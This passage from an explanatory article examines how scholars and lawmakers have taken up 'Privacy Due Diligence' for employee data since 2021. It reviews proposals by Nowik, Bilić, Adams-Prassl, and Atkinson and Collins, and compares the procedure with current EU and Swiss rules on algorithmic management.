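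They would try collective agreements before changing the law. The telecoms company Swisscom already has one with the unions syndicom and transfair. It includes rules on the use of data and makes both those rules and employee appraisal systems subject to employee participation. Such agreements can give workers more say than the law does, but only where a union is strong enough to negotiate one. Wildhaber and Ebert say that companies don't seem to use this option often.

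Even if the workers' representatives had a veto, the rest of Privacy Due Diligence would still be necessary. Most of the drivers might welcome faster routes if the company paid them a bonus, and their representatives might agree to the new schedule, but the driver with the bowel disease would still have nowhere to stop.

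## What have scholars and lawmakers done with the idea since 2021?

Nowik adopts the 2021 article's whole procedure for ride-hailing and delivery platforms. Bilić cites the article on the risks to employee data and on privacy by design, then makes her own proposal. Neither reports a trial at any employer, so they don't show whether Privacy Due Diligence works in practice. Lawmakers have also introduced some similar duties, but this doesn't show that the article influenced them.

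### Transport platforms

Platforms are a demanding test for the procedure because their software does much of a manager's job. According to Nowik, Uber's privacy policy mentioned automated decisions that set prices, match drivers with passengers and deactivate users with low ratings. Some platforms also score drivers on how likely they are to commit fraud and use the score when allocating jobs. A driver with a bad score might get less work without learning that the score exists.

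Consultation alone wouldn't reveal such a score, because drivers can't complain about something they have never heard of. The platform would have to disclose it first. Drivers who work through an app may also never meet, which makes it harder to find someone who can speak for them. Nowik mostly restates the four steps and doesn't work through these difficulties.

While the EU was still negotiating its Platform Work Directive, Nowik wanted the directive to ban biometric identity checks. He notes that the facial recognition software Uber used was often inaccurate, particularly for people of colour. He also wanted to ban profiles that predict workers' behaviour, such as whether they will join a union. Under Privacy Due Diligence, a platform would weigh these harms against its own interests. A ban would take that decision away from the platform, so Nowik apparently doesn't trust the procedure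 to deal with the worst practices.

### Bilić's combined approach

Bilić thinks companies should combine due diligence with privacy by design, because due diligence alone is not enough. Due diligence would guide a company's policies and risk assessments, and privacy by design would shape its software. At the parcel company, for example, the assessment might show that dispatchers shouldn't see how long each driver stops. Programmers could then remove the screen that shows this, so that a new manager couldn't turn it back on.

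This is sensible but not a large departure from the 2021 article, whose gap analysis already covers technical safeguards. Bilić's examples don't test the combination either. Most are products from companies such as Microsoft, SAP and Cisco that show less data about individuals or explain more clearly what they collect.

Bilić's more important demand is that the law make due diligence compulsory and hold companies to account for results as well as procedure. An employer couldn't then meet its duty just by holding meetings. However, she doesn't explain how an authority would measure the results. It could count missed breaks fairly easily but would struggle to measure whether employees feel free to talk to a union.

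She also misstates the law in Croatia, where she works. She writes that employers there have no legal obligation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they introduce surveillance, because Croatia has not yet implemented the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. But the obligation comes from Article 35 of the GDPR, which applies directly in every EU country. Atkinson and Collins (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights at Work*, conclude that the kind of algorithmic management they describe falls within that article. A Croatian employer that wants to score its staff with software must therefore assess the risks first.

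Bilić also says that Croatian law doesn't require employers to consult employees' representatives about monitoring, although earlier in the article she describes employers' duty to consult the works council on new technology and get its approval for decisions on processing employees' data. This doesn't affect her narrower point that Croatia's labour and safety laws don't require a human rights impact assessment. She recommends a combined assessment covering human rights and data protection, and closer cooperation between the data protection agency and the labour inspectorate.

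### Adams-Prassl's blueprint

One of the article's own authors has since proposed rules that would leave employers less discretion. Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, presents a blueprint for regulating algorithmic management that he and four Oxford colleagues published in 2023. It contains eight policy options:

- bans on the most harmful monitoring
- fewer legal grounds for using algorithmic management
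- information for individual workers
- information and data access for their representatives
- a human decision on every dismissal
- a right to have a person review other decisions
- consultation before the employer introduces or changes a system
- a yearly impact assessment

The yearly assessment comes closest to Privacy Due Diligence. It largely matches what Wildhaber and Ebert recommended in their 2023 opinion, so Ebert, Wildhaber and Adams-Prassl now all support assessments that outsiders can read. Under the blueprint, workers' representatives and regulators would also see the confidential parts.

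Adams-Prassl and his colleagues explain why the GDPR's assessment isn't enough. Employers don't have to publish it, and the duty to ask for employees' views has proved very weak. The assessment may also miss systems that use anonymous data. For example, the American supermarket chain Whole Foods used software to predict which of its stores were likely to unionise. A company could close a store because of such a prediction without processing any data about an identifiable person, so the GDPR might not apply.

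The blueprint would ban that prediction, as well as monitoring outside work, in private spaces such as bathrooms, and during conversations with workers' representatives. These bans are the main difference from Privacy Due Diligence, which leaves such decisions to the employer. Some practices are harmful enough that there is little reason to let each employer weigh them again. An impact assessment is more useful for practices such as route planning, which can help drivers or exhaust them depending on how the employer uses it.

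Bilić wants Croatian employers to justify monitoring by legitimate interest, with safeguards, instead of consent. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors exclude both grounds in their blueprint. They argue that almost every employer has a legitimate interest in running its business smoothly, so this ground could justify nearly anything. They would allow algorithmic management only where it is strictly necessary for the employment contract, or necessary to meet a legal duty or protect someone's vital interests. The system would also have to be proportionate and capable of doing its job. This would protect workers better, but an employer might struggle to show that even a fairly harmless tool was strictly necessary for the contract.

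Dismissal is the only decision for which the blueprint always requires a person. If managers had to approve hundreds of decisions a day, they would probably start approving them without looking. In his 2025 note, Adams-Prassl goes further and doubts whether a general right to a human decision should exist. He prefers targeted bans and chances for people to shape a system beforehand, challenge its decisions afterwards and review its overall effects. Consultation and repeated assessment therefore remain central to his approach, but the law would require them.

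### Adding collective bargaining

Atkinson and Collins, two British labour lawyers, also want employers to assess algorithmic management before they introduce it. They argue that a court case can take so long that the technology has changed before the judgment. They want employers to consider all the rights that a system might affect, including health, free expression and the right to join a union, whereas Ebert and colleagues focus on privacy.

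One of their examples is an app for engineering workplaces that records how quickly each worker completes a task. It finds the fastest person and sets everyone else a target of 95% of that speed. Someone assessing only the app's effects on privacy might ask whether it needs to record names, but removing the names wouldn't help a worker who physically can't keep up.

A union could refuse to accept such a target, which is why Atkinson and Collins combine assessment with collective bargaining. They think each would strengthen the other if employers published their assessments, because the union would learn what the software does and could negotiate over it. In one British dispute, members of a small union protested against fingerprint scanners for clocking in and out, and the employer stopped introducing them. Privacy Due Diligence does not give employees this kind of leverage over their employer.

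Bargaining has limits too. An outside software supplier may refuse to make changes that a union and employer agree on. More fundamentally, most British workers have no union to negotiate for them. Atkinson and Collins (2024), in *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work*, report that only 23% of people employed in the UK belong to a union and that collective agreements cover 26%. Union presence is particularly low in some sectors where algorithmic management is most advanced.

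They conclude that bargaining alone can't protect British workers. They propose trained "Technology Representatives" in workplaces and a regulator that would license algorithmic management systems. Developers would also share liability when their systems infringe workers' rights. That liability would give a software supplier a reason to answer the parcel company's questions, whereas Privacy Due Diligence relies mainly on the employer to ask them.

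### Would it become a box-ticking exercise?

Bilić warns that an employer can complete every step of an assessment and change nothing, and Atkinson and Collins give the same warning. The parcel company, for example, might hold a meeting, write "risk to breaks: low" on a form and keep the same impossible schedule. A compulsory procedure could even make the problem worse, because an employer could point to the completed form when a driver complained.

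British health and safety law requires employers to assess the risks of any significant change in working practices and to consult their staff about the health and safety implications of new technology. In their 2024 paper, Atkinson and Collins report that employers often treat these duties as little more than box-ticking. They blame underfunded inspections and workers' inability to sue over a breach of the regulations. This is the judgement of two specialists, who don't compare workplaces before and after the duties came in. But it's a worrying precedent for privacy due diligence, because an inspector can probably spot an unguarded machine more easily than an unfair use of data.

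France in 2017 and Germany in 2021 passed laws requiring large companies to carry out human rights due diligence. Bilić cites them as part of a move from voluntary standards to binding law, but she doesn't examine whether they have improved the treatment of employees' data. Her case for compulsory due diligence therefore rests mainly on the weaknesses of the voluntary kind, which are a good reason to try legislation but don't show that it would work.

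Courts can sometimes review whether an impact assessment is adequate. In 2020, the Court of Appeal in England and Wales examined the one South Wales Police had written for its facial recognition system, and held that the police had failed to assess the risks to people's rights properly. The ruling is encouraging, but someone had to know enough about the system to bring the case. Employees usually can't read their employer's assessment, so they have little chance of showing that it is inadequate.

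The objection is therefore strongest against an assessment that only the employer sees. If the company published it, drivers could at least compare what the company wrote with what happens on their routes. They would still need someone with the power to act on any difference, such as a court, an inspector or a strong union.

### What the law requires now

Four sets of rules contain parts of what Ebert, Wildhaber and Adams-Prassl proposed. The table compares the main duties in these rules with the four steps. It leaves out EU employers' separate duties under the GDPR.

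| Step | Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive | Platform Work Directive | AI Act | Swiss data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map the effects | Identify harm to listed rights, including privacy | Assess the risks and ask workers for their views | Rights assessment, but not for most private employers | Assess high-risk processing |
| Find the gaps | Part of identifying harm | Evaluate effects on working conditions at least every two years | No separate duty | No separate duty |
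| Rank and reduce the risks | Prevent or reduce harm, with the most severe and likely first | Change or stop a system that violates workers' rights | Suspend a system that presents a serious risk | Plan protective measures |
| Anchor privacy at work | Complaints procedure, monitoring and public reporting | Human review of important decisions | Human oversight and monitoring | Seek advice if a high risk remains |

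The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive matches the procedure most closely, but it covers very few employers. The version that the EU adopted in 2024, which Bilić describes, applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million. Campaigners estimated that it would cover only about 5,500 companies. In early 2026, the EU raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and companies don't have to comply until July 2029. A parcel company with 3,000 drivers could have fallen under the original directive but is too small for the amended one.

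The amendments also weakened enforcement. They lowered the 2024 version's maximum fine from 5% to 3% of worldwide turnover and removed its EU-wide right to sue for damages, leaving such claims to national law. Losing that right is unfortunate, given that Atkinson and Collins blame the box-ticking in British workplaces partly on workers' inability to sue. But even the original right would have been hard for a driver to use, because the driver would have had to prove that the company was at fault and that its failure caused the damage.

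The Platform Work Directive has a much narrower subject but gives workers a clearer role. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Article 8 of the directive requires a platform that assesses the risks of its automated systems under the GDPR to ask workers and their representatives for their views, and to give the representatives the finished assessment. This is stronger than the GDPR's consultation duty. But an ordinary parcel company that employs its own drivers wouldn't count as a platform.

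The final text includes some of what Nowik wanted. Platforms may not process personal data to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union. They also may not identify a worker by searching a database of faces, but they can still compare a driver's face with that driver's own stored photograph, a check Nowik wanted to ban too.

Adams-Prassl says that the directive enacted several elements of the blueprint, including the rule that a human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. This overlap does not show that the blueprint influenced the directive. The blueprint itself cites an earlier draft of the directive as a model for some of its proposals, such as limits on collecting data about workers' emotions. Adams-Prassl does not say that the directive enacted any part of Privacy Due Diligence.

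The AI Act treats software for recruiting, promoting, dismissing or monitoring workers as high-risk in most cases. Employers must assign competent people to oversee it. Before using it, they must also tell affected workers and their representatives, which is a weaker duty than consulting them. The part of the Act that most resembles Privacy Due Diligence is an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but the Act requires this mainly from public bodies and companies that provide public services, so most private employers don't have to do one.

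The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for workplace systems. A separate ban on software that infers employees' emotions has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

Switzerland, where the research behind the article began, has not made Privacy Due Diligence compulsory, although Wildhaber and Ebert have suggested that the law should require due diligence for monitoring systems. Its revised data protection act, in force since September 2023, requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing but doesn't require employers to involve their staff in it. Employees have to rely on their separate consultation rights under labour law. Swiss companies also have some due diligence duties, but these concern child labour and minerals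 from conflict areas.

Workers elsewhere may have less protection. Abraha (2025), in *Navigating workers' data rights in the digital age*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), counts more than 162 countries with comprehensive data protection laws, but some jurisdictions exclude workers from them. The main international guidelines on workers' data aren't binding and predate the widespread use of electronic monitoring. In March 2024, the ILO's governing body decided to convene experts from governments, employers and unions to discuss the subject, which is only an early step towards a binding standard.
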